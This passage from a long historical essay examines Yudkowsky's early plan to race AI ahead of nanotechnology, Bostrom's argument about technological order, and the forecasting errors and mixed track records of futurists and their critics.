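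He rejected venture capital partly because of the deadline. Building a company would take too long, and by the time it went public "the planet will probably have fried". He proposed a charity instead, the Singularity Institute, to pay for the first prototype, support volunteer programmers and eventually fund the final AI. He thought $100,000 to $1 million would pay for one or two projects, and $100 million to $1 billion might be enough to beat the nanowar deadline. For comparison, he noted that the Foresight Institute had spent $404,000 in 1997.

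Under his plan, supporters would also oppose attempts to regulate AI and would evade any regulations that passed. If American laws became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

His "nightmare scenario" was that the institute's board would lose its nerve when the AI was almost ready to run. Its members might insist on safety rules he considered unworkable, or stop the AI research and switch to uploading. He wanted the engineers to be free to leave with the code if that happened. He thought a mature board would have to accept some risks, including leaving the seed AI alone.

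This was the most dangerous effect of the deadline. A board that hesitated before switching on the first superintelligence would have been doing its job, but someone who expected nanowar within a few years could see the delay as a threat to everyone's life. Yudkowsky had other reasons for distrusting boards, including a general dislike of concentrated power.

When the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he dropped much of this plan, including the volunteer programmers, in favour of a small private team.

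### Bostrom's argument about order

Bostrom made a more careful case for getting AI first in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He began by arguing that a technology is hard to ban if it is profitable and needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violations do little harm, but a single violation of a ban on machines that can eat the biosphere could kill everyone.

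Bostrom thought people had more control over the speed and order in which technologies arrived than over whether they arrived. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, drugs, protective equipment and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it would mean deploying defences before many countries or groups could build nanotechnology weapons.

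He applied the same idea to superintelligence. A superintelligence could advise governments and speed up work on defences against nanotechnology, which would shorten the period when only the weapons existed. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the danger from superintelligence. So if people were going to face both dangers eventually, it would be better to face superintelligence first. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so anyone who thought uploads were a safer route to superintelligence than AI might prefer to have nanotechnology first.

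The argument about order is sound if the AI turns out well, but it does not show that anyone should hurry. Even if people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point "no matter what", as Bostrom wrote, their chance of surviving them could depend on how long they had spent preparing.

The general principle has held up better than this application of it. Someone who followed the principle in 2002 would have invested in vaccines and disease monitoring, which were useful whichever technology came first. The hard part is deciding which technologies are protective. Bostrom's list included surveillance, which he acknowledged a dictator could also use.

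### When does rushing make sense?

To illustrate the decision with invented figures, suppose rushing would bring superintelligence ten years sooner. In each of those ten years, nanotechnology has a chance *h* of killing everyone. An unhurried AI project ends in disaster 20% of the time and a rushed one 40% of the time. A successful AI removes the danger from nanotechnology.

If people wait, they have to survive all ten years and then succeed with the AI, so their chance is (1 − *h*)^10 × 0.8. If they rush, their chance is 0.6, whatever *h* is.

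| Yearly risk from nanotechnology | Survival if they wait | Survival if they rush | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 60% | Rush |
| 2.8% | 60% | 60% | Equal |
| 1% | 72% | 60% | Wait |
| 0.1% | 79% | 60% | Wait |

A wrong estimate of the yearly risk can reverse the policy. Someone who believes the risk is 5% when it is really 0.1% will rush to save humanity and instead cut its chance of survival from 79% to 60%. The yearly risk from molecular nanotechnology is practically zero until somebody builds an assembler, and nobody has built one in the 27 years since Yudkowsky's message.

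The result also depends on the other figures. If rushing saved only two years, waiting would give a 72% chance of survival even with a yearly risk of 5%. If a rushed project failed 60% of the time, waiting would also be safer at that yearly risk, with a 48% chance of survival compared with 40% for rushing.

The sum also explains how Yudkowsky could recommend speed almost regardless of the odds that an AI would be hostile. If waiting doesn't make the AI safer, the two projects are equally likely to fail, and any risk from nanotechnology is a reason to rush. He seems to have believed something close to this. In January 1999 he told Billy Brown that keeping an AI sane was mostly a matter of not doing stupid things, and that he had already written down most of the major precautions. He added that he would not ask for more time, even though he was only 19, because Zyvex would not wait.

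Less extreme estimates would have favored waiting. Participants in the 2008 Oxford survey gave nanotech weapons a median 5% chance of causing extinction before 2100. Even if all that risk fell within the ten years in question, waiting would give a 76% chance of survival, against 60% for rushing. Brown himself thought humanity had very good odds of surviving the new technologies without an early AI.

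### From speed to safety

Yudkowsky changed his mind about AI in stages. He had previously expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover the right morality for itself. By early 2001, he was telling the Extropians list that his default assumption had moved from objective morality to "Friendly AI", an AI that its makers design to be good to people.

At first this made little difference to his strategy, according to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, a 2008 essay in which he looked back on this period (available on Read the Sequences). He treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan in case he was wrong about morality. He gave up the idea of a huge open-source project but still wanted to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money. He also kept repeating the usual arguments that governments could not control new technologies. Because he admitted his mistake gradually,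 he could repair his case for speed after each admission.

The larger change came in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls looking back at his AI proposals from 1997 and realising what they would have done if anyone had managed to carry them out. He decided he had to stop and admit that he did not know how to build a safe AI. This was embarrassing because people in the field respected those who were ready to write code. He also saw that his careful arguments for going at full speed had supported what he already planned to do.

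He did not tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because he thought that would be too prideful. But he had fully intended to build the AI, so he did not use having no code ready to run as an excuse.

His memory of the earlier period is not completely reliable. In the 2008 essays he describes his younger self as assuming that progress towards superintelligence was good "without a hint of danger". By this he may have meant that he trusted a superintelligence to do what was right, even if that was bad for humans. But the coin-flip message shows that by 1999 he knew a superintelligence might treat people badly, and the archive shows that he still recommended speed.

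Others kept debating whether to race after Yudkowsky gave up the idea. In the comments on his *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected that making an AI safe would probably take longer than building a powerful one. He concluded that a cautious group was unlikely to finish first and that its work might not affect the future. Vladimir Nesov replied that beating other risks matters only if you can bring about a better outcome than they would. Carl Shulman thought it could be right to give up some precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but that this reasoning fails when people use it in a biased way.

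All three points fit the calculation. Nesov warned about the failure rate of a rushed project, and Legg about the chance that caution achieves nothing because someone else rushes anyway. Shulman's point is the most useful in practice, because someone who already wants to build an AI can easily choose figures that favour speed.

### Did the ranking cause any of this?

Yudkowsky already wanted to build a superintelligence when he became afraid of nanotechnology. In November 1996 he told the Extropians that greater intelligence mattered far more than material abundance. *Raised in Technophilia*, another of the 2008 essays, dates his alarm to 1997 or 1998, when he noticed others on his side of the argument saying that nanotechnology would be easy to manage. He then decided to hurry AI so that it would come before nanotechnology. He wrote that this was what he had been planning to do anyway, "but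 now, with a different reason".

His account is credible because the admission makes him look worse and the 1996 message supports it. He would probably have tried to build an AI even if he had never heard of grey goo. He also had practical reasons for choosing AI. In December 2002 he wrote that he would gladly share his ideas for enhancing human intelligence, but that such a project would need at least $100 million a year, which nobody was offering.

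There is better evidence that the ranking affected the pace and design of the work. The 2010 target, the refusal to wait for a company to grow and the fear of a hesitant board all appear in documents that give nanotechnology as a reason. He was an impatient teenager when he began, so nobody can say how different the plan would have been without the ranking.

He changed course because he raised his estimate of how badly a rushed AI could go, not because nanotechnology had failed to arrive. In late 2002, even his earliest date for nanowar, 2003, was still in the future. In the calculation, he revised the 40%, and *h* played little part in the change.

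The rush did little direct harm. A few people spent about two years on designs and a programming language that led nowhere, and they never came close to building a dangerous machine. It also meant that the Singularity Institute already existed when its founder became worried about AI. The institute then spent its time on the danger from AI, which it had nearly ignored, and helped bring it to wider attention. Without the rush there might have been no institute, but that lucky result doesn't justify the bad argument that led to it.

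### Rules, studies and a call to stop

The Foresight Institute responded to the dangers of nanotechnology with voluntary rules, the Foresight Guidelines, which it began drafting at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Their central rule was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in an uncontrolled natural environment. They also discouraged designs that could evolve.

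The guidelines were a sensible precaution against accidents but offered no protection against weapons, since an attacker would ignore them. Nobody has built a replicator of the kind they describe, so they have not yet applied to anything. But they took few resources to produce, and engineers would need something like them if the recent work on placing carbon atoms ever led to self-copying machines.

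Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002 to prepare for the political consequences of molecular manufacturing. They proposed a single international programme to develop the technology before competing countries did so in secret, and to produce small factories with built-in limits on what they could make. Like Yudkowsky, they wanted the safe version to come first, so their plan was urgent only if the technology was near. Much of their detailed planning has gone unused so far, but their emphasis on arms races over grey goo was still an improvement on the popular debate.

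In a 2000 essay, Bill Joy called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge to limit research into technologies he considered too dangerous. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent, and suggested inspections and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction.

Most of the network rejected this. The engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel was depressed for months about grey goo after reading *Engines of Creation*, but cheered up when people who tried to design it found it harder than they expected. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (Toth-Fejel, 2000), he argued that anyone who understood intelligence well enough to build it into machines could also use that knowledge to make people smarter. He expected humanity to muddle through "with only a few major catastrophes".

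Bostrom's objection to bans was stronger, because it did not depend on optimism. But his own alternative could have required far more violence to enforce than anything Joy proposed. He imagined a laboratory building the first assembler when designs for dangerous replicators were already on the internet and no defence was ready. He thought responsible countries would then have to restrict assemblers and monitor their use. If a country refused to join them and persuasion failed, he thought the others would be obliged to use force, even if that country had attacked nobody. He wanted them to use no more force than necessary, and suggested compensating the country's people afterwards.

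His conclusion is hard to avoid if every part of the scenario is true. The danger is that a government might act on a mistaken forecast, as one would have by going to war over Yudkowsky's dates. Nobody has acted on the proposal.

Governments did not adopt Joy's ranking either. His essay may still have slowed molecular nanotechnology by giving scientists and officials another reason to avoid assemblers, but it is impossible to separate that effect from the effect of the work's technical difficulty.

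A narrower form of relinquishment looks more practical. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 asked researchers not to create one kind of organism, while Joy had questioned large parts of three fields.

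## Which errors of reasoning recur?

Eight errors of reasoning recur in the forecasts that failed. Most of them also led to at least one forecast that came true, so finding one in an argument is a reason to check the argument more carefully, but not enough to reject it. The sceptics made two recurring mistakes of their own.

### From possible to soon

The most common error was to assume that engineers would soon build whatever the laws of physics allow. In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, distinguished between what is physically possible, meaning that it doesn't contradict the laws of nature, and what is technically possible, meaning that people can build it. Drexler's calculations were evidence that assemblers are physically possible, but Yudkowsky's guess of 2010 required them to be technically possible within about a decade, and he had very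 little evidence for that.

Nordmann thought people came to treat possibilities as facts without noticing, an error he called the "if and then" syndrome. For example, a speaker begins by supposing that molecular manufacturing might be achievable within 20 to 50 years, and ends by insisting that everyone must prepare for global abundance. Nordmann objected that people have only so much ethical concern and should not waste it on "incredible futures".

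One of his own examples, the worry that lawmakers would have to decide whether to hold machines responsible for crimes if they acted more independently, has since become much more credible. AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision. Inferring that a technology would arrive soon because it was possible worked better for AI because anyone could measure the growth in computing power, which gave a rough idea of when machines might become capable. Nobody had a similar way to estimate how far off an assembler was.

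A related error was to expect one breakthrough to lead quickly to all the others. In a 1999 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that 100 kilobytes of information from the future could specify a protein that would build a device that would "give us nanotechnology overnight". John Seely Brown, who ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and the social researcher Paul Duguid made fun of this habit in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They wrote that futurologists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. Protein designers have since taken the first step on Drexler's route, but they are still a very long way from an assembler.

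AI is the strongest example in favour of expecting a great deal from one breakthrough. Training large neural networks has produced software that can write text and code, recognise images and predict how proteins fold. But getting from AlexNet to today's models took years of growth in computing power and spending.

Many of the forecasts also covered whether someone could build a technology, but not who would pay for it, do the work or want the result. Brown and Duguid compared Joy's essay to the 1950s prediction that every house would have its own small nuclear reactor. That prediction followed easily from the trend towards smaller and cheaper machines, but it left out the protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties which together greatly slowed the growth of nuclear power.

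Brown and Duguid, who had worked with Drexler and Merkle at Xerox, accepted that the two men's simulations had shown molecular devices to be feasible in theory. But they noticed that nobody had laid out a detailed route from the simulations to a practical system, and concluded, correctly, that useful devices were probably decades away. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* noted that the American government had still spent no research money on this kind of nanotechnology, although a National Research Council report had called for experiments in late 2006. Forecasters in 1999 would have chosen a later date if they had asked who would fund the work.

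The people who predicted the growth in computing power mostly ignored demand too, but this didn't spoil their predictions because the demand came from other uses. People who wanted better video games paid for the development of the graphics chips that researchers later used to train neural networks.

### Graphs that outrun their causes

Extending a trend is reasonable while its cause keeps operating, but the trend must also measure what the forecast is about. In the same 1999 essay, Yudkowsky recalled a graph of the smallest thing people could manipulate, which reached the size of an atom in about 2035. He thought this was far too late, because researchers at IBM had already spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms. But they had done this some 45 years ahead of the graph and still had no assembler. The graph was measuring the wrong thing, because moving an atom is only a small part of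 building a machine out of atoms.

The network's favourite graph was Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nordmann pointed out that chip manufacturers used it as a roadmap, so it came true partly because they worked to meet it. Futurists then drew similar curves for technology as a whole, although nobody was working to that timetable.

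Extrapolating from the trend in chips worked well within computing. Bostrom's dates for faster supercomputers were correct, and the increase in computing power mattered a great deal for AI. The method failed when people used it to date advances whose timing did not depend on chips, such as the chemistry of an assembler or the scanning of a brain.

### How many steps, and how many routes?

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, reported that people tend to overestimate the probability that several events will all happen (a conjunctive forecast) and underestimate the probability that at least one of them will (a disjunctive forecast). If seven independent events each have a 90% chance, all seven will happen only 48% of the time. If each has a 10% chance instead, at least one will happen 52% of the time. Most people would probably not guess that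 the second outcome is more likely.

Adding detail to a prediction can make it seem more likely when it is in fact less likely. In one experiment, some professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although their event could happen only if the first group's did. The invasion made the story more convincing because it supplied a reason for the break.

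Forecasts of a nanotechnology disaster had the same weakness, because a short version of the story left out most of the steps. For nanotechnology to cause a catastrophe by 2015, for example:

1. Somebody had to pay for the research.
2. The assembler had to work.
3. It had to be able to copy itself.
4. Somebody had to design a weapon for it to build.
5. A person or government willing to use the weapon had to get hold of it.
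6. The defences had to fail.

If a disaster requires six steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.8^6, or about 26%. Someone who considers only two of the steps, building an assembler and misusing it, and gives each an 80% chance, gets 64%.

Reassuring stories can also depend on several things all going right. Yudkowsky imagined someone arguing that no one needed to worry about nanotechnological war, because a United Nations commission would develop the technology first and keep it from spreading until a perfect shield was ready. If any part of that plan failed, the result could be fatal.

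The opposite error is to list the steps of only one route to an outcome that has several. In 2001 a sceptic could have asked whether Yudkowsky would raise the money for his planned seed AI, find brilliant programmers, finish the new programming language and turn out to be right about how minds work. The sceptic would have correctly given the plan almost no chance, but would have been wrong to conclude the same about general AI, because other people built it by a different route. Hanson made a similar mistake when he judged the prospects for AI largely by how hard it would be to design a mind by hand.

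If three independent routes each have a 26% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.74^3, or about 60%. Adding the three chances instead is an easy mistake, and it double-counts the cases in which two routes succeed.

| Number of routes at 26% each | Chances added together | Correct figure if the routes are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 52% | 46% |
| 3 | 79% | 60% |
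| 4 | 105% | 70% |

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that someone who wants an event to look likely can list many routes to it, overestimate the probability of each one slightly and arrive at near-certainty. In practice people rarely add up the probabilities. They just call their case "disjunctive" and leave the listener to imagine a high total.

The title refers to an error that Yudkowsky had described earlier in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each one, or about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the other two, whereas Silver's method implied 25%.

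Yudkowsky thought the main fault was a failure to update. If Trump had already won four stages, he was clearly a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, so his chances at the last two should have risen. The same could be true of nanotechnology. If somebody has built a self-copying assembler, molecular engineering has turned out easier than the doubters expected, and a weapon is probably easier to build too. With invented chances of 80%, 80%, 90%, 90%, 95% and 95%, the combined chance of all six steps is 47%, compared with 26% if every step stays at 80%.

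He also noticed that people are reluctant to give any single step a chance close to 100%. A motivated sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

Yudkowsky advised against multiplying the probabilities of successive steps at all, which goes too far. He had called the blogger Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of the odds that cryonics would work an "absolutely ridiculous" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied in a note added to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that each of his figures already assumed success at the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far likelier than the rest. If both statements are correct, multiplying the figures is the right way to get the answer.

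### The worst use and the most vivid story

In 1999 Yudkowsky expected the first uses of nanotechnology to be purely destructive. The assumption that a technology's first use will be its worst has a poor record. Protein designers first used their skill to study proteins and make medicines. Most people first used language models for help with writing and programming. Nobody is known to have used the mousepox result in an attack. The people who develop a technology are usually paid employees working on a product, and a catastrophe would harm their own interests.

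The assumption did hold for nuclear fission, which the United States used in bombs in 1945, six years before anyone generated electricity with it. But an army was paying for the work in the middle of a world war. The assumption is much more likely to hold when the first customer is a government that wants a weapon, which is the situation Gubrud feared for molecular manufacturing.

Another error is to let one vivid scenario stand for a whole class of dangers. Yudkowsky cites an experiment with groups of business students who were about to travel to Bangkok. The researchers asked each group how much it would pay for terrorism insurance on a different part of the trip.

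| What the insurance covered | Average offer |
|---|---|
| The flight home | $17.19 |
| The flights in both directions | $13.90 |
| The entire trip | $7.44 |

The cheapest policy covered everything the other two did. A bomb on a particular flight is much easier to picture than an attack at some point during a trip.

A specific danger can draw more concern than a broader one. People argued for years about grey goo, machines that eat the biosphere, while the broader danger of an arms race between automated factories got much less attention. Yudkowsky similarly suggested in 2006 that people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnological war with China than for a defence against nanotechnological attack from any source, although the defence would protect them against more threats.

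Some vivid scenarios proved useful anyway. Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculator keeps pursuing its stated goal long after any sensible person would stop, and people can check for the same fault in much weaker machines. Grey goo also remains partly useful, because biologists now fear that mirror bacteria, like the robots in that scenario, would copy themselves and have no natural enemies.

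### Hearing from people who already agree

People who hear mostly from those who share their view can mistake repetition for confirmation. The 2008 Oxford survey and the apparent agreement among the five organisations both had this weakness.

Excessive deference continued after nanotechnology fell from the top of the list. *The problem of graceful deference*, an essay that calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the danger from AI, argues that people who worked on that danger copied his priorities too readily and put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build the technology. The essay calls this a "distributed correlated failure". When a hundred people adopt one man's opinion, their agreement can look like independent support, but it adds very little evidence that he is right.

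A closed circle can also protect a correct idea. In the 1990s, a student who took general AI seriously would have found few respectable academics to talk to, and the Extropians list kept the subject alive. The list also had more disagreement than its reputation suggests. Three years before Yudkowsky gave up his race, Den Otter already thought superintelligence was more dangerous than nanotechnology, and Finney doubted that either was close. These were useful warnings, but Yudkowsky did not act on them at the time.

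### What the sceptics got wrong

Sceptics often called something impossible when it was only hard. Yudkowsky recounts in his chapter that the physicist Enrico Fermi said "Nuts!" when Leo Szilard proposed that a nuclear chain reaction could be used in weapons. Fermi thought the possibility too remote to investigate, but in 1942 his own team produced the first controlled chain reaction. Smalley made the same kind of mistake when he presented the difficulties of mechanically guided chemistry as fundamental barriers.

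In the same short article, Brown and Duguid were right about nanotechnology and much less right about AI. They wrote that robots could not learn "in any significant way", and that computer science was about as far as it had ever been from matching a five-year-old's language and common sense. This was a fair description of the machines of 2000, but they also predicted that robots would lack common sense for a long time, and language models have since acquired a good deal of it. They based that prediction mostly on how poor the existing machines were, rather than asking what steps were missing, as they had for nanotechnology.

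Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, was one of the transhumanists' most persistent critics. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (2007), he argued that their hopes were religious ideas in technical language. In his account, superintelligence replaced God's knowledge, extreme longevity replaced his power, and limitless abundance replaced his goodness. He told readers they did not need to join "a marginal Robot Cult" to take part in the politics of technology.

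Carrico's criticism of the network's logic was often good. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), he denied that technology as a whole was accelerating, because some lines of research speed up while others stall or disappear. The different fates of AI and assemblers fit that description well. He also mocked the belief that anything logically possible and desirable would eventually become practical.

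But Carrico then argued that, if AI's supporters were as confused as they seemed, Moore's Law was no more likely to produce a superintelligence soon than a growing pile of sand. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the forecast has not failed. Carrico was also right that chips were not enough on their own, but the comparison was poor because faster chips, unlike more sand, helped AI advance. They had helped AlexNet win its contest the year before, and they were one of the main reasons for the progress that followed.

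The second mistake was to treat the community's oddness as evidence against its claims. Its members hoped to live forever, and some planned to have their heads frozen, but this has no bearing on technical questions such as whether a carbon atom will bond to silicon. A contributor to The New Atlantis, who shared much of Carrico's hostility to transhumanism, thought Carrico's cult comparison was mostly wrong and that repeating it made him "sound as insular as his targets".

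The newer label "TESCREAL" has the same limits. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined it for a group of beliefs that includes transhumanism, Extropianism and the expectation of a Singularity. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. It may help a historian trace who influenced whom, but it is little use for judging forecasts, because it covers both Yudkowsky, who expected nanotechnology by 2010, and colleagues who thought that date was far too early.

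Oddness can still be a reason for caution about dates, because people who badly want a technology, especially one that might save their own lives, are likely to expect it too soon. That is a reason to look for mistakes in their estimates, but somebody still has to find them. In 2006, Yudkowsky advised dealing with an opponent's factual errors before diagnosing a bias, because "every true idea which discomforts you" will resemble some psychological error. His advice applies equally to anyone who uses a list of errors like this one.

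### How far to trust Yudkowsky

In his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky treated human extinction from AI as practically certain. Garfinkel responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He urged people to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but to give his estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he still considered extremely high.

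He gave six examples of what he saw as overconfidence on Yudkowsky's part. Two were forecasts that had plainly failed. Yudkowsky had predicted that nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and cause extinction by default, and that his small team would probably build a transhuman AI at about the same time. The next three were open to dispute. Yudkowsky had been very confident about a sudden AI takeoff from a basement, had treated his early arguments about AI risk as nearly decisive when they still had important gaps, and had relied on "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. The sixth was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account.

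Garfinkel considered the nanotechnology forecast especially relevant because it was so similar to the later one about AI. In both cases Yudkowsky believed, with much more confidence than most people who had studied the question, that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the first forecast, and one compared it to a silly school essay. Garfinkel answered that very few people that age decide that a technology will kill everyone within a decade, start an organisation to prevent it and spend years on the work. Garfinkel is right that this was a considered belief. Still, a 1999 forecast is weaker evidence about a man in his forties than a recent one would be.

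The defenders also pointed out that Yudkowsky had disowned his early work. On his website, he told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Those forecasts are still part of his record, but if he learned from them, he would be less likely to repeat their mistakes.

Yudkowsky has shown more evidence of learning from his errors than Garfinkel found. In his 2006 chapter, he admitted that he had once given a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. He called this "complete gibberish" and wondered where he had got the numbers. In a later dialogue he quoted his 1999 prediction of nanowar before 2015 as an example of being simply wrong. But the lesson he drew was mainly not to invent precise dates and details. He could follow it and still be too confident that the outcome will be extinction.

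Another objection was that Garfinkel had picked cases that made Yudkowsky look bad. Garfinkel had said so himself, calling the examples "cherry-picked" and adding that a complete review would give a better impression of him. The examples therefore show that Yudkowsky made large, confident mistakes, but not how often he was wrong.

In the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, while people who never say anything bold will look reliable. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted people to correct for that and still take his general view seriously. Suppose Yudkowsky gives a 90% chance to the claims behind his research and everyone else gives 10%. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, then give it 30% of the weight and the other view 70%. The result is about 20%, twice what it would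 be without Yudkowsky. Ngo thought a factor of two would seldom change a funding decision.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that the exact probability can matter enormously. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing extinction by disease makes a difference in only one future out of 10,000, compared with half of them if the chance is 50%. Someone dividing money between the two dangers needs more than a general sense that Yudkowsky is worth listening to.

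Ngo also thought it significant that many people concerned with these risks had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them may have been deferring to him. Garfinkel noted that "Death with Dignity" caused a strong reaction even though it contained no substantial new argument.

After the discussion of his essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel conceded that he had not supported its central claim, because he had never properly weighed the failures against Yudkowsky's long experience of the subject. He would either defend the claim fully or present the essay as "some evidence about the reliability of Yudkowsky's risk estimates". He said he had used the first examples that came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists, and might now leave out the one about coherence arguments.

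He stood by his view that the record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also maintained that the first person to take an idea seriously may not be the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers have had longer to think, but they may be attached to their theories, and some were early only because they were too confident.

The narrower version of Garfinkel's argument still holds after the replies. Yudkowsky's two clear failures were large and central to his work, so they are a good reason to discount his stated probabilities when he is nearly certain of disaster. They are weak evidence about whether his arguments are sound. His choice of subject has held up far better than his numbers, since he was working on the dangers of AI long before most experts thought there was anything to discuss.

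## Were they worse forecasters than others?

The early futurists did badly on molecular nanotechnology by almost any standard. People with much better forecasting credentials have since made errors of a similar size on AI, in the opposite direction. Any comparison is rough, though, because scorers disagree widely about how accurate long-range forecasters usually are.

### Three science fiction writers

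Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics often replied that nobody can predict that far ahead. Karnofsky tested this objection in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) by looking at the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. They were famous for their stories, so choosing them did not favour people who were famous for lucky predictions.

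He hired the research group Arb, which gathered about a third of the three men's non-fiction, in 475 files of essays, books and interviews. Arb extracted hundreds of predictions and paid contractors to score them. The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty from one (already generally known) to five (no existing trend to base it on). Nearly all the predictions looked at least 30 years ahead.

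Asimov got about half of his predictions right, including some that were detailed and far from obvious. Clarke had a similar hit rate, but his correct predictions were less impressive. Heinlein got about 35% right, and some of those were very easy, such as that nobody would travel through time. He also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have conquered it, so one of the two was certain to be right.

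Karnofsky called the overall record "fine". He thought it showed that people who make a modest effort can say something useful about the distant future, and that modern AI forecasts, which involve much more work, deserve more trust. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But Arb published its scores so anyone could check them, and offered $5 for each cell a reader persuaded it to correct.

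### A much harsher marker

The blogger Dan Luu reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He took his futurists from Wikipedia's list, to avoid picking favourites, and checked predictions old enough to judge. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% for accuracy, Kurzweil 7% and the British futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others made predictions too vague to score.

Luu blamed the worst forecasters' records on their habit of applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about, and on their failure to study their past mistakes. He found better records among people with deep knowledge of one field, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%. That comparison is less reliable because Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory.

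Karnofsky and Luu reached different results partly because they scored different people's predictions. Publishers also affect which predictions survive to be scored. A commenter on *disappointment in the future*, a discussion of predictions made in 1999, observed that publishers choose the most exciting forecasts from a wide range of authors. Those forecasts tend to assume fast change, so published predictions are more likely to be wrong than unpublished ones. The same probably applies to the Extropians, whose boldest messages are the ones people still quote.

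Scorers also disagree about how to grade vague and hedged claims. Karnofsky was willing to count a "weakly true" prediction as a success, whereas Luu thought anything short of true was false. Luu also refused to grade statements that something "may" happen, because no outcome could prove them wrong. This is reasonable, but it excludes a forecaster's most cautious statements from the score.

Two scorers can agree on what happened and still give the same futurist very different scores. In an invented example, a futurist makes 100 predictions. Ten are true as written, 20 are nearly true, 40 are false, and 30 say only that something may happen, which it does in 20 cases. A strict scorer drops the 30 hedged predictions and counts 10 successes out of 70, or 14%. A generous scorer also counts the nearly true predictions and the hedged ones that came true, which makes 50 successes out of 100, or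 50%.

A hit rate also means little without a baseline. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% in Luu's review, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions, but anyone could score 100% by predicting only near-certainties. Karnofsky found the accuracy rates reported in two academic reviews of futurism, 76% and 37%, hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

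Professional futurists provide one possible baseline. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) examines a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. A panel of experts later judged fewer than half of the predictions correct and on time. About 80% of those on computers and communications succeeded, which fits the early futurists' better record on computing power than on chemistry.

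Even professional forecasts are often impossible to check. Mullins reports that a team extracted 769 long-term forecasts from 17 documents but could verify only 435 (57%). The documents were formal studies, so the share would probably be lower for a mailing list.

The best baseline would be what other people predicted about the same questions at the same time. Drexler's record looks mixed by this test. In 1986 he expected a worldwide hypertext system within a decade, when hardly anyone else did, and the World Wide Web arrived within that time. Few of his contemporaries expected assemblers within a few decades, and so far the doubters have been right.

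### One set of predictions, several scores

Kurzweil's record has had more scrutiny than anyone's. According to Wikipedia (2018), he judged 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they were likely to come true within a few years, for a total of 102, or 94%. Of the rest, he called three partly correct and two about ten years off. The last was wrong, though he said it had been a joke.

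His admirers often quote an accuracy rate of 86% across 147 predictions, which counts near misses as successes. Luu checked the Wikipedia list of predictions that one admirer cited as evidence and judged it 7% accurate.

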